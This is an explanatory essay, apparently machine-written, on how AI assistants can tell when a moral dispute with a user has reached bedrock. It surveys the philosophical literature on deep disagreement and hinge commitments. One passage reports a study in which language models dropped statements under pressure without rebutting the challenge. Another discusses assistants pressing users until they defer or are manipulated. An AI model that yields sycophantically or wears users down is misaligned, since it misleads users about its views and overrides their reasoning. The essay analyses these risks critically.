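# Recognizing bedrock moral disagreement in AI conversations with users

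## What it means for a moral argument to reach bedrock

Many moral disagreements end when one side learns a fact, notices a mistake in its reasoning, or finds that the two sides meant different things by a word. Others continue even after these problems are resolved, because the two sides start from different commitments about what matters. Philosophers have discussed such disputes since the 1980s, mostly under the name "deep disagreement". They matter for the design of AI assistants because users argue with assistants about topics such as abortion, war and eating animals. In such an argument, the assistant has to judge whether further reasons could help and, if not, how to say so.

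In this invented exchange, a user tells an assistant that assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to end their life, should stay illegal. The assistant asks why. The user says patients will be pressured, and that an old woman who already feels she is a burden will take the offer as a hint. The assistant replies that places that have changed the law may have records on this, and asks what the user would think if the records showed little pressure. This doesn't move the user much, who says that palliative care, the treatment of pain and distress in people who will not recover, is enough anyway, so nobody needs to die this way. The assistant asks about patients whose pain even the best care can't control. The user concedes that there may be a few, but says that killing is not medicine and that a doctor who does it has stopped being a doctor. The assistant asks what the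 user would think if the law gave the task to someone else and nobody called it medicine. The user says that would be just as bad, because a life is not ours to end. The assistant asks why not, and the user answers that it simply isn't.

Whether patients will come under pressure is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because researchers have to decide what counts as pressure and the people who could best report it have died. Whether palliative care is enough is also mostly factual, though the answer depends on the standard for "enough". "Killing is not medicine" is partly a claim about words. If "medicine" means treatment that aims at healing, someone can accept the sentence and still support assisted dying. If it means whatever doctors may rightly do, the sentence only restates the user's conclusion. A dispute is verbal if it disappears once the parties stop using the contested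 word and say what they mean by it. The assistant tested this by taking the doctor out of the story, and the user still objected.

That leaves "a life is not ours to end", which may be bedrock, but the assistant has not yet asked whether the user would keep it if their other beliefs changed. The user may hold it because they believe that God gives life and that only God may take it. If they would drop the principle on losing that belief, it is a derived value judgement, one that depends on a belief about how things are. It is a basic value judgement if they would keep it whatever they came to believe.

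A *bedrock moral disagreement* is a moral dispute that would remain if both parties agreed on the facts, reasoned without error and meant the same things by their words. The user's principle leads to such a disagreement only if someone else holds a conflicting view, say that a dying adult may choose when to die, and would still hold it under those conditions. No real conversation meets the conditions, so an assistant can only estimate what disagreement would remain if one did.

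The definition also fits parts of a dispute better than whole topics. Two people who disagree at bedrock about whether a life is ours to end may both oppose an assisted-dying bill because they fear its safeguards are weak, while people who agree on that principle may split over the bill because they read the evidence differently. Caprioglio Panizza (2025), in *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities*, similarly notes that much of the abortion debate concerns when and why the law should permit abortion, with limits that run from 6 to 24 weeks. She thinks deep moral disagreements are rare. If she is right, an assistant that assumes a user has reached bedrock because the topic is abortion or assisted dying will usually be wrong.

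*Deep disagreement* is a related term with a different definition. Robert Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), used it for disputes that arise from a clash of framework propositions, which are background commitments that settle what counts as a reason and that people do not normally argue for. Fogelin held that argument cannot resolve such disputes, but other philosophers contest this. In the assisted-dying case, the clash might be over the patient's own wish. A supporter treats "she asked for it" as the strongest reason. The user may see it as no reason at all, just as a child's asking for a cigarette is no reason to hand one over. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, takes deep disagreements, including practical ones, to be essentially disputes over what counts as good reasoning.

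The terms "deep disagreement" and "bedrock moral disagreement" usually apply to the same moral disputes, but a disagreement can be deep without being a bedrock moral one. A creationist and a geologist disagree deeply about the age of the Earth, but that is not a moral disagreement. Or suppose the user had said that they would never believe a study of assisted dying, whoever ran it. The disagreement over pressure would then be deep, because the parties would share no way of checking who was right. It would still not be a bedrock moral disagreement, because it might end if they came to agree on the facts.

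### Heated, long and unresolved disputes

In an ordinary disagreement, people agree on how to settle it, even if they haven't done so yet. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of two friends who work out a restaurant tip in their heads and get £6 and £4. They agree on the percentage, so they fetch the bill and do the sum again. Moral disputes are seldom so easy to settle, and several things can make one seem to have reached bedrock when it has not.

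Fogelin points out that a disagreement can be intense without being deep. People can get angry over arithmetic, for example. Moral disputes can also become heated because positions on questions such as abortion and immigration come to mark membership of a group, as *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. A challenge to the position then feels like a threat to the person. A user may therefore defend a shaky factual claim forcefully because of what it means to them, which makes their forcefulness fairly weak evidence of what the claim is based on.

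A refusal to change one's mind is harder to interpret. In *Deep Agreements*, Baumtrog (2024) recounts an interview that the comedian Jordan Klepper conducted during Donald Trump's first impeachment. A supporter told Klepper that Trump was innocent and agreed that stopping witnesses from testifying would amount to admitting guilt. When Klepper told her that Trump was doing this, she thought for a while and said, "I don't care." Baumtrog suggests that her agreement with a political movement had become part of who she was, and that a clash between two people with such commitments would be a deep disagreement. That alone would not meet the definition of bedrock, because the supporter had accepted a test and then declined to apply the result.

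"I don't care" and "it simply isn't" sound much alike, but they differ in whether the speaker has already accepted premises that lead to a different conclusion. So far, the user in the invented exchange has not accepted any such premises.

The length of an exchange is also weak evidence that it has reached bedrock. In *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, Björkholm (2025) argues that a disagreement is deep when each attempt to resolve it uncovers new points of disagreement, which stem from underlying commitments. The assisted-dying exchange fits that pattern, since every answer from the assistant brought out another reason. But the same pattern appears when someone has settled on a conclusion and uses whatever argument comes to mind. A conversation may also run to forty turns because the assistant keeps repeating itself.

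A disagreement is most easily mistaken for bedrock when evidence is missing. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* (Melchior, 2023) distinguishes practically, temporally and fundamentally irresolvable disagreements. A disagreement is practically irresolvable when an everyday obstacle prevents the parties from settling it. For example, both would trust a third person's verdict, but they have run out of petrol and cannot reach her. It is temporally irresolvable when no method for resolving it is available yet, as when nobody can currently perform the decisive experiment. It is fundamentally irresolvable when no method would ever resolve it. The dispute about pressure on patients could well be temporally irresolvable, if no country has collected the right records, but it would still be a dispute about facts.

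Melchior adds that people can end a disagreement without settling the question. If the evidence on pressure is poor, the user and a supporter of assisted dying may both conclude that nobody knows, and then they no longer disagree on that point. Some authors count such justified suspension of judgement as a rational resolution, meaning one reached through reasons, while others reserve the term for agreement on an answer. The broader definition is often more useful for an assistant, because agreeing that neither side can know yet is better than holding confident, opposite guesses. This still leaves open what the law should do in the meantime, and that question may involve a value judgement.

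### The spade and the hinge

The image of bedrock comes from section 217 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he discusses what justifies a person in following a rule the way they do. In one of the book's examples, a teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 1004 after 1000. The teacher can explain again and give more examples, but the pupil could misunderstand those too, and eventually the teacher has nothing more to offer. When the justifications run out, Wittgenstein writes, "I have reached bedrock, and my spade is turned." He is then inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

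Wittgenstein used the image of bedrock to discuss following rules, which is some way from a moral quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) places his main reflections on rules in sections 138 to 242 of *Philosophical Investigations*. The bedrock in those sections is mostly shared, and he remarks in section 240 that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. Later writers applied the image to disputes. Melchior quotes the philosopher Michael Lynch, for whom a disagreement over a fundamental principle "has hit bedrock". In that case, two people have run out of justifications at different places. Wittgenstein's sense of the term still applies well to disputes in one respect, because a person must exhaust their justifications to reach bedrock and not merely decline to give any.

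The companion image, the hinge, comes from *On Certainty*, which Wittgenstein wrote in notebooks from 1949 to 1951. In sections 341 to 343, he writes that we can ask questions and have doubts only because we leave some things undoubted, and he compares these to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He says that this belongs to the logic of scientific investigation, and that we are not merely making do with assumptions because we lack the time to check everything. In work that follows these remarks, a *hinge commitment* is something a person holds fast so that doubting and giving reasons are possible.

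That misreading could arise in the assisted-dying case. The user may assume that patients will come under pressure without ever having looked into it. They could check this assumption tomorrow without disturbing much else they believe. But if "a life is not ours to end" is a hinge, it determines which considerations the user will weigh at all when discussing death.

Wittgenstein's own examples of hinges include having two hands and never having been to the moon, and philosophers dispute whether moral convictions can be hinges. Caprioglio Panizza thinks that the value of life and the value of bodily autonomy are hinges for the opposed sides on abortion. *On Certainty* also provides only weak support for a theory of hinges. P. M. S. Hacker explains in the preface to a new edition (2025) that the first editors selected the text from Wittgenstein's notebooks and published it in 1969. Penelope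 Maddy stresses in *Wittgenstein on Hinges* (2019) that it is first-draft material, and she doubts that Wittgenstein would have ended up endorsing a theory of hinges.

### Party, adviser, explainer

What it means for an assistant to stop arguing depends on its position in the dispute.

The assistant may be a *party* to the disagreement. For example, the user says that assisted dying should stay illegal, and the assistant argues that it should be legal. Stopping then means leaving the disagreement unresolved. An assistant can also argue a side it has been assigned. CONSIDER, a prototype by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, presents users with an opposing opinion generated by a language model to help them clarify their own values. Since the tool does not aim at agreement, a conversation can succeed even if neither side changes its position.

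It is unclear whether an assistant that argues in its own voice has any bedrock of its own. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes tests in which a conversation gave language models reasons to withdraw a statement they might be expected to hold firmly, but no evidence against it. We would expect a person defending a core commitment to reject the challenge before giving up the commitment. When models gave way, they withdrew the statement without rejecting the challenge. An assistant that tells a user "you and I start from different places" may therefore be accurate only about the user. It could more safely say that the user and many people who favour assisted dying start from different places.

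As an *adviser*, the assistant helps with a dispute between people. Suppose the user's sister supports assisted dying, the two have been arguing about it since their father fell ill, and the user wants to know how to change her mind. Stopping here means advising the user that more argument is unlikely to work, and perhaps turning to how the family can make decisions while they disagree. The assistant would be judging someone it has never heard from, based on her opponent's account. The sister may have reasons that the user has forgotten or never listened to. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she can't be persuaded, the user may give up on a conversation that could have made progress.

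As an *explainer*, the assistant isn't trying to win anyone over, only to lay out a dispute, such as when a student asks why people disagree about assisted dying. In this role, stopping means ending the explanation at the point where one side holds that a life is not ours to end, the other denies it, and neither derives its view from anything further. That can be a good place to end, but the factual questions should come first, because much of the argument depends on them and a student who hears only that "people have different values" learns nothing about them.

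Users move an assistant between these positions without saying so. The user in the invented exchange could ask, "What do you think?", and an assistant that had been drawing out reasons would then have to decide whether to become a party to the disagreement.

### Two ways to go wrong

*Stopping too early* means calling a dispute bedrock while a factual, logical or verbal way forward is still open. If the assistant had answered the worry about pressure by saying that it comes down to personal values, it would have mistaken a factual claim for a value judgment, and the user would have left with an unexamined belief about the world. This error is easy to miss because it looks like respect for the user's values.

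*Pressing too long* is continuing to argue when more reasons are unlikely to help and the burden on the user is growing. The user has said that a life is simply not ours to end. Suppose the assistant has checked that no further belief stands behind this, and then offers a thought experiment, then another, then a comparison with turning off a ventilator. One of these might show the user something new. By the sixth argument, the user is more likely to be defending themselves than thinking, and if they give in, it is hard to tell why. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues raise this problem for tools that count a shift toward the middle of an opinion scale as success. A person who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to something that sounds authoritative. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine adds a moral worry, that people who have run out of reasons will be tempted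 to get their way by manipulation or other means.

An assistant can make both mistakes in one conversation. It might accept without question the claim that palliative care is enough, then spend an hour arguing about whether a life is ours to end. Avoiding one mistake does not prevent the other. A rule such as "stop after three exchanges" would cut off some factual disputes before they were resolved and let some bedrock ones run two exchanges too long.

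## Whether deep disagreements can be settled by argument

It makes sense for an assistant to keep arguing with a user who has said "it simply isn't" only if further reasons might still help. Fogelin thought that in a deep disagreement they could not. Many later writers reject his conclusion, but they object to different steps in his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can argue with each other only if they share a background of beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for settling their differences.
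2. The parties to a deep disagreement lack that background for the matter in dispute.
3. Argument therefore cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

Fogelin then went further and concluded that no rational procedure of any kind can resolve one.

### The background to an ordinary argument

Fogelin's model of a normal argument is two people running errands. One wants to take a road that lets them pick up the fish last. The other wants to go to the supermarket last because the ice cream will melt. The first says that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and the second replies that it is Saturday. These few words are enough because both people know the roads and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream, and neither needs to say so.

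Turner and Wright's *Revisiting Deep Disagreement* (2005) showed how much such exchanges leave unstated. In one example, students find their professor's office open and empty, with a steaming cup of coffee on the desk, and conclude that she will be back soon. They take for granted that coffee cools, that it doesn't appear on desks by itself, that nobody leaves a cup out to signal that they have gone home, and so on without end. Someone who lacked much of this knowledge would need an education, which a one-line argument could not provide.

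People also need to agree on how to settle a question. If two baseball fans disagree about which of two players hit more triples last year, they look it up. One fan can point out an error in a record book, but Fogelin thinks that if that fan distrusted record books in general, the other would have nothing useful to say.

Even the words people use to criticize an argument depend on this shared background. Calling someone pig-headed means saying that they are ignoring reasons whose force they would recognize if they had less at stake. The charge makes no sense if they would reject those reasons in any context. So Fogelin distinguishes a deep disagreement from one that continues because somebody is being stubborn. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and careful. He claims that argument becomes impossible to the extent that the shared background is missing.

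### Abortion and quotas

Two people who disagree about abortion can agree on when a fetus's heartbeat begins, when brain waves first appear and when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred. They may still disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Fogelin argues that they cannot settle this by citing principles that apply only to beings with that status.

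His other example is affirmative action quotas, which reserve places for members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair to individuals. Some people who benefit have never suffered from prejudice, while others who have get nothing because they belong to no listed group. Some people who lose out under quotas never gained from past discrimination. Supporters can accept all of this. They reply that the white majority mistreated black people as a group, so one group now has a claim against the other. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin writes that he doesn't see how anyone could decide between them.

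Fogelin thinks that bringing these assumptions into the open and arguing about them directly will not settle the disagreement. Suppose someone says that a fetus is a person because an immortal soul enters the egg at conception or shortly afterwards. If asked why anyone should believe that, they will refer to a religious tradition that rests on revelation and faith. Their opponent wanted a single claim to test, but now faces a whole system of beliefs, models and habits that support one another. Fogelin borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for such a system, although he warns that the phrase is dangerous.

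It isn't clear why belonging to a system should put a belief beyond argument. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, objects that people can still discuss the beliefs in such a web one at a time, along with whatever supports each one. This may be long and unsettling, but it isn't impossible. The abortion example is also a weak example of *bedrock moral* disagreement. If the person would drop their objection on ceasing to believe in souls, it was a derived value judgement. The quota example is a better candidate, because agreement on the history and the statistics would not settle the question of group claims.

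Fogelin adds in a note that deep disagreements can also arise from differences in people's preferences, which may make them even harder to resolve. He says little more, but a clash of basic values seems closer to this kind of case than to a dispute about souls.

### Changing one's mind without an argument

Turner and Wright separate two claims that Fogelin did not distinguish. The modest claim is that argument cannot settle some disputes, and the radical claim is that no rational means can settle them. Fogelin supports the radical claim with Wittgenstein's remark in *On Certainty* that persuasion comes at the end of reasons, which Wittgenstein illustrates with missionaries converting people. But the radical claim doesn't follow from the modest one unless argument is the only rational way to change one's mind.

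Turner and Wright think people can plainly change their minds rationally without any single argument persuading them. Paleobiologists use details of molecular biology, mutation rates and the fossil record to argue that all living things share an ancestor from two or three billion years ago. Most people can't assess that argument, and adding a few sentences to it wouldn't help. After several years of study they might be able to, and they would have changed their minds rationally. People learn this way from books, courses and ordinary experience, and they must learn a good deal before they can follow arguments at all.

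This seems enough to defeat the radical claim as a general thesis. It helps less with moral disputes, where the parties may not agree on who needs educating or in what. Turner and Wright admit that even much wider experience often does little to reconcile "different pictures of the good". A user who opposes assisted dying might change their mind after sitting with a dying parent, while their sister might leave the same bedside more opposed than before.

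A discussion can end in agreement without being rational. Turner and Wright compare the way people "work out their differences" to an unruly jury, in which good reasons mix with cajoling, eloquence, social pressure and veiled threats. People who disagree deeply may also disagree about which of these was used, for example whether a comparison was instructive or just slick.

### Building common ground

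The modest claim assumes that the parties must share enough beliefs before they begin to argue. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, instead treats shared beliefs as something people reach by arguing. They can show that their own view has hidden strengths or that the other view has hidden weaknesses, and they can find faults in their own beliefs. Lugg agrees that nobody can yet resolve the dispute about quotas. But the two sides might find arguments that do not depend on whether groups have rights, or negotiate a policy that both can accept for now.

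Turner and Wright accept that this happens in local politics, for example when residents argue about whether to build a stadium with public money. They doubt that it works the same way when people share much less. Davson-Galle (1992) raises a similar doubt in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, asking how, step by step, a discussion could produce agreement that was not already available.

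In Davson-Galle's example, Jill argues that people should not be equal before the law because some are smarter or more literate than others. Jack replies that she is using "equal" in two senses, one for abilities and one for legal rights. If Jill already knew the difference and was being careless, Jack has only reminded her of it. If she didn't know it but her other beliefs can establish it, he can argue from those. In both cases they had enough in common from the start, so the disagreement was shallow. The hard case is when nothing Jill believes supports the distinction. Jack can then only present it to her and hope that she sees it, much as he might open a blind to let someone see that it is raining. Davson-Galle calls this step non-rational because Jill accepts the distinction without being given a reason for it.

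This defends the modest claim well but the radical claim poorly. Looking out of a window is a sensible way to find out about the weather, even though it is not an argument. The comparison is less reassuring for ethics, because people who consider the same moral case often see different things in it, whereas people at the same window nearly always agree about whether it is raining.

Phillips attacks the premise more directly. She argues that people need to share only enough language to understand each other and certain commitments about how to argue, not any beliefs about the topic. They must be willing to examine a belief when someone challenges it, respond rationally to evidence, let each other speak, and be sincere. They also need the skill to find out what they actually disagree about. On this view, even the fan who rejects the record book may have a good reason, such as having found errors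 in other books from the same publisher or having attended every game himself. The two fans can then discuss which evidence is stronger.

Phillips also thinks that Fogelin and his defenders chose the wrong examples of resolved disagreements. They compare abortion with the question of which groceries to buy next, which is obviously easier to settle. A fairer comparison would be with serious disagreements that people have resolved. She adds that an argument may weaken a belief over weeks before the person gives it up, so a conversation that ends without agreement has not necessarily failed.

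Fogelin's best reply is that the shared rules may themselves be in dispute. *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity* (2018) makes the general point against his critics that the problem he described also affects the argumentative resources they rely on. Wee gives an example of how this could happen. A vaccine sceptic hears of children who first showed signs of autism soon after an injection, and treats these cases as the clearest possible evidence. A scientist shows the sceptic population statistics, and the sceptic concludes that the statistics must be missing something. Both would say that they follow the evidence, so telling them to respond rationally to it would not bring them any closer to agreement.

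Phillips could answer that the two sides can argue about what good evidence is, and she describes the difficulty as practical. Her example is two doctors with very different ethical beliefs, who would need hours to work through their differences but have only minutes to decide on a treatment. But a practical difficulty may be enough for Fogelin's claim. As Henderson (2020) points out in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Fogelin never spoke of impossibility in principle, and his claim can be read to mean that argument gets harder as people share less until, in some cases, it is impossible in practice. The case of the two doctors fits that reading quite well. Arguing may still be useful, since a reason that doesn't persuade someone at first may persuade them weeks later.

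### Suspending judgement

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman objects to the conclusion itself. He counts a disagreement as rationally resolvable if some set of arguments and evidence ought to lead the parties to stop disagreeing, whether or not they would in fact respond that way. If one of them gives in to a bad argument, that doesn't count as a rational resolution.

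Suppose two fans disagree about who won the 1955 World Series because the encyclopedias they trust conflict. Feldman says both should suspend judgement until they learn more. That would resolve their disagreement, though they still wouldn't know who won. He thinks a disagreement about whether groups have moral standing can also be resolved, because the total evidence supports the claim, counts against it or is neutral, and in each case there is an attitude that both people ought to take.

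Feldman considers three ways to defend Fogelin. The first is that each person may have evidence that the other lacks. Feldman replies that they can usually share it, or at least report that they have it. The second is that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He replies that each should then recognize that the other's view is acceptable too, which makes it hard to say what they are still denying. The third is that framework propositions are beyond rational assessment. If so, he says, nobody is justified in thinking that their own are correct, and both sides should suspend judgement.

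Under the last reply, people with moral commitments may have to give up a great deal. Suspending judgement about a baseball result takes little, but someone who suspends judgement about whether a life is ours to end gives up the commitment that led them to oppose assisted dying. That alone does not make Feldman wrong, since he insists that personal stakes have no bearing on what the evidence supports. A more serious problem is that it's unclear what would count as evidence about such a principle. Feldman uses "evidence" broadly enough to cover whatever supports a framework proposition, but concedes that he doesn't know what Fogelin meant by "styles of acting and thinking". His argument works for basic values only if evidence can count for or against them, which philosophers also dispute.

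Henderson objects that this kind of resolution settles too little. Adapting an idea from Isaac Levi, she imagines two people, one certain that a claim is true and the other that it is false. When they discover their disagreement, both stop being certain. They now agree only that the claim is either true or false, and they could have agreed on that before exchanging any arguments. She calls an argument *productive* if it increases their common ground in relevant ways. A *substantial* resolution requires common ground on everything important to the issue. She thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can achieve a substantial resolution, and Feldman's answer largely doesn't address that question.

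Suspending judgement can be progress, as in the dispute about pressure on patients. But an assistant should not report that an argument has settled a question when it has only made both people less sure. Patterson (2014), in *The Methodological Usefulness of Deep Disagreement*, suggests that the whole debate has defined success in argument too narrowly. On this account, Fogelin assumed that people argue to win, and that an issue is resolved only when one side does. Patterson thinks that argument is at least as much about coordination. If so, people who never agree about quotas could still use argument to work out how to run a workplace together.

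### Different measures

*Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement* (Godden and Brenner, 2010) uses a distinction from P. M. S. Hacker between normal disagreements, in which people apply the same concept and get different results, and deep ones, in which they differ over the concept itself. Similarly, two people who measure a table with the same ruler and get different lengths can measure it again, but that will not help if they are using different rulers.

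The concepts can differ only so much before there is no disagreement left. Godden and Brenner imagine two peoples who both use the word "blah" but accept it in different situations and never agree on what counts for or against it. At some point, an observer would conclude that the word has two unrelated meanings and that the two peoples do not disagree at all. A real disagreement therefore requires a good deal of shared understanding. Deep disagreements occur where two uses of a word partly overlap, as when people agree on what would follow from a claim but not on what would support it. So Fogelin's premise about the missing background cannot be true without qualification, because people who shared no background at all could not disagree about quotas or anything else.

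Wee applies a similar idea to quotas. For one person, fairness is mainly about everyone having the same opportunity, and for another it is mainly about groups ending up with similar results. They disagree about which measure should govern hiring, though their dispute can look merely verbal. If both stopped using the word "fair", the first would still want to judge each applicant without regard to group, and the second would still object to the results. Better definitions would make the disagreement clearer but wouldn't settle it.

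Argument within either measure won't settle which one to use. Godden and Brenner think reason still has a role, which they call "rational persuasion", and conclude that argument is crucial to resolving deep disagreements, though it plays a different part than in normal ones. Wee takes a similar position, holding that concepts respond to human needs and that adopting a new one can be rational in a broader sense than following a proof. For instance, someone who thinks of fairness only in terms of individuals might consider a firm that treats every applicant alike but has hired almost nobody from one neighborhood in thirty years. They might decide that their idea of fairness leaves out something they care about, or they might see nothing unfair in the firm.

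Henderson rightly asks whether all such proposals describe rational argument or only persuasion. In the example, much depends on why the person changes their mind. If the case shows them something they already cared about, it works like an ordinary reason. If they change their mind because the story is moving and the speaker is likeable, it is hard to see what makes the persuasion rational. An observer may find it difficult to tell which has happened.

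### Questions that lead nowhere

Björkholm gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in the conversation itself. She uses a branch of the philosophy of language that treats conversation as depending on three kinds of shared information. The *common ground* is what everyone takes for granted. The *to-do lists* set out what each person should or may do, including general norms such as being truthful. The *questions under discussion* are those the speakers are trying to answer. A context is *defective* when the speakers make different assumptions about any of these.

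Some defects do little harm, because they never affect the topic or because one speaker is ready to give up the assumption. Others are hard to correct, because the assumption is central to how a speaker sees the world. A context is *severely* defective when the assumptions differ so much that the speakers cannot hold a rational, cooperative conversation. Björkholm argues that deep disagreements occur in such contexts. Her examples show how each part can fail:

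- **Common ground:** one person takes it for granted that a fetus has a soul from conception, and the other believes that nobody has a soul.
- **To-do lists:** one person assumes that everybody ought to trust medical experts, and the other thinks that people ought to trust different sources.
- **Questions under discussion:** one person asks whether the soul of the fetus is sacred, and the other cannot answer yes or no without accepting that there are souls.

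She considers the faulty questions most important, because people normally make progress by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Two people who want to know where Frida is can ask whether she works on Thursdays, but the answer helps only if both know that today is Thursday. In a deep disagreement, an easier question may fail because the two sides don't share an assumption like this. A supporter of vaccination asks what most medical researchers recommend, and the sceptic gives the correct answer. They now agree on what the researchers recommend but are no closer to agreeing on vaccination, because the sceptic doesn't think people should follow the researchers' advice. In other cases, the new question starts another dispute. They ask whether vaccines are dangerous and disagree about that too, so they have more questions left to settle.

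This helps explain why the assisted-dying exchange could feel stuck even though the assistant kept asking reasonable questions. A question about pressure on patients moves the conversation forward only if the user would treat the answer as relevant. An assistant can check this by asking what would follow from each possible answer before looking for the answer itself.

But the examples do not show that every possible question would fail. The vaccine dispute is largely about facts and whom to trust, and a different source might persuade the sceptic where the medical researchers did not. Björkholm herself considers whether one speaker could adopt some of the other's assumptions for the sake of the conversation, though she has doubts. In *Shared Grounds, Shifting Agreements*, Pérez Chico (2025) questions the assumption that disagreement means rational communication has failed. He places deep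 disagreements at the threshold between shared and divergent ways of understanding. That seems closer to how people actually debate abortion, since opponents often understand each other's arguments well enough to predict them.

### What "deep" means

Some of these authors mean different things by "deep disagreement." Arroyo's *What are Deep Disagreements?* (*Informal Logic*, 2024) sorts the definitions in the literature into two models.

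On the *logical* model, a deep disagreement concerns a belief that nobody could support or refute with good reasons. Arroyo illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose during the Second World War between staying with his mother and joining the resistance. Sartre found that the command to love one's neighbor does not specify which neighbor, and that either choice seemed to violate Immanuel Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. He concluded that no justification existed and told the student to trust his feelings.

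On the *dialectical* model, each side may have good reasons, but the other side cannot accept them because its wider system of beliefs is too different. The philosopher Richard Rorty described the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over the motion of the planets this way. The two men differed about the standards of evidence in astronomy and about what to do when observation conflicted with Scripture. But Paul Boghossian replied that Bellarmine reasoned much as we do and had only reached a surprising conclusion about the authority of one book, the Bible.

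Whether argument can settle a deep disagreement depends on which model of deep disagreement one adopts. On the logical model it cannot, by definition, so the question is whether any such disagreements exist. To show that one does, a philosopher would have to go through the arguments on both sides and show that none has any force, a formidable task for a topic like the moral status of the fetus. On the dialectical model, the answer varies from case to case. Two people may have more or less common ground, they may settle some points and not others, and a reason that one opponent rejects may persuade another.

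Arroyo finds both models in Fogelin's paper. When Fogelin writes that deep disagreements are immune to appeals to facts, he seems to mean that some beliefs are beyond all reasons. When he describes systems of mutually supporting beliefs, he seems to mean that people lack reasons acceptable to both sides. This partly explains why later authors dispute different claims. Feldman mainly denies that any proposition is beyond assessment, while Lugg and Phillips mainly deny that people need much in common before they start arguing. According to Wee, other authors define deep disagreement more narrowly, as a difference in worldview, in principles about evidence, or in hinge commitments.

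A bedrock moral disagreement is closer to the logical model, because the parties have no mistake left to correct. But the definition leaves open whether one of them might change their view through experience or adopt a new concept for good reasons. It also leaves open whether they need to settle the bedrock disagreement to settle the practical one. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article *A Defense of Abortion* argued that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person. If that argument succeeds, two people could agree about the law and still disagree about what a fetus is. Mary Anne Warren replied two years later that any convincing defence of abortion needs the premise that the fetus is not a person, which would make the disagreement about personhood central again.

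## Hinge commitments and whether morality has any

Fogelin drew on *On Certainty*, and many later writers explain deep disagreements as clashes between hinge commitments, the things people take for granted in order to doubt and give reasons at all. If a user's opposition to assisted dying rests on a hinge, arguing against it directly will probably achieve nothing. Whether a moral view ever rests on a hinge depends on what hinges are, which philosophers dispute, and on whether any moral conviction is one.

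### Three accounts of hinges

The usual argument that nobody can justify a hinge assumes that whatever justifies a belief must be more certain than the belief itself, a principle Arroyo traces to Aristotle. In normal circumstances, people are as certain that they have two hands as they are of any evidence they could offer for it, including seeing them. So nothing could support the belief or count against it.

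Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, concludes that hinges are neither rational nor irrational, and that holding one is different from having an ordinary belief. He describes four of their properties:

- People are completely certain of their hinges.
- They do not choose them or treat them as assumptions that they could drop. The commitment is visceral.
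- They seldom state them, and show them mainly in how they act.
- Reasons do not affect them directly. Someone who realizes that they have no grounds for thinking they have hands will go on using them as before.

Pritchard rejects the apparent implication that people with different hinges cannot reason with each other. If it were right, someone who grew up where everybody took God's existence for granted would judge evidence one way and someone from a secular home another, with no common standard between them. He argues that all of a person's hinges express a single overarching commitment, the "über hinge", that we are not radically mistaken in our beliefs. A person's other beliefs determine which hinges it produces. One person is certain that they are speaking Chinese and another that they are speaking English, but the underlying commitment is the same. When the other beliefs change, a hinge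 can become an ordinary belief. People are normally certain that they have hands, but a patient who wakes up in hospital after a serious car crash may sensibly check.

Like Godden and Brenner, Pritchard thinks that people need a good deal in common to disagree at all, so any two people who can argue must share many hinges. They can use this common ground for what he calls a "side-on" approach. Each tries to change the other's surrounding beliefs instead of attacking the hinge they disagree about, and over time either person's hinge may change as well.

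Gariazzo, in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, objects that Pritchard's examples of resolvable disagreements have special features that other deep disagreements lack. Pritchard concedes that some deep disagreements may be impossible to resolve in practice, and denies only that they are impossible to resolve in principle. For an assistant, the practical difficulty matters more than the question of principle, because the assistant could begin a side-on discussion in one conversation but could hardly expect to see the result.

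Annalisa Coliva holds that hinges are part of what makes rational inquiry possible. *Disagreement Unhinged, Constitutivism-Style* (Coliva and Palmira, 2021) describes a dispute between Lucas, who says there are physical objects, and Georg, who says there are none. Lucas points out that we all seem to see tables and chairs, but Georg denies that such experiences come from objects outside the mind. A Humean sceptic would add that Lucas's assumption isn't rational, because it is rational to believe only what evidence supports. Coliva and Palmira reply that rationality should also cover the assumptions people need to have any evidence from their senses. They treat this as a dispute over which concept of rationality to use, and they think theirs is better because it explains why everyday reasoning, in which the sceptic also takes part, is rational. On their account, people can therefore resolve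 the dispute rationally even though no evidence could prove the hinge.

Coliva's account allows for far fewer hinges than Wittgenstein's examples suggest. "Nobody will ever land on the Sun" is very hard to doubt, but people could trust their senses without it, so Coliva and Palmira count it as merely an entrenched belief. To tell hinges from entrenched beliefs, they propose imagining a disagreement about the claim and asking whether observation or pure reasoning could resolve it. If neither could, the claim is a hinge. This test may be a good way to classify hinges, but it would not help an assistant decide when to stop arguing, because the assistant would already need to know that reasoning could not settle the dispute.

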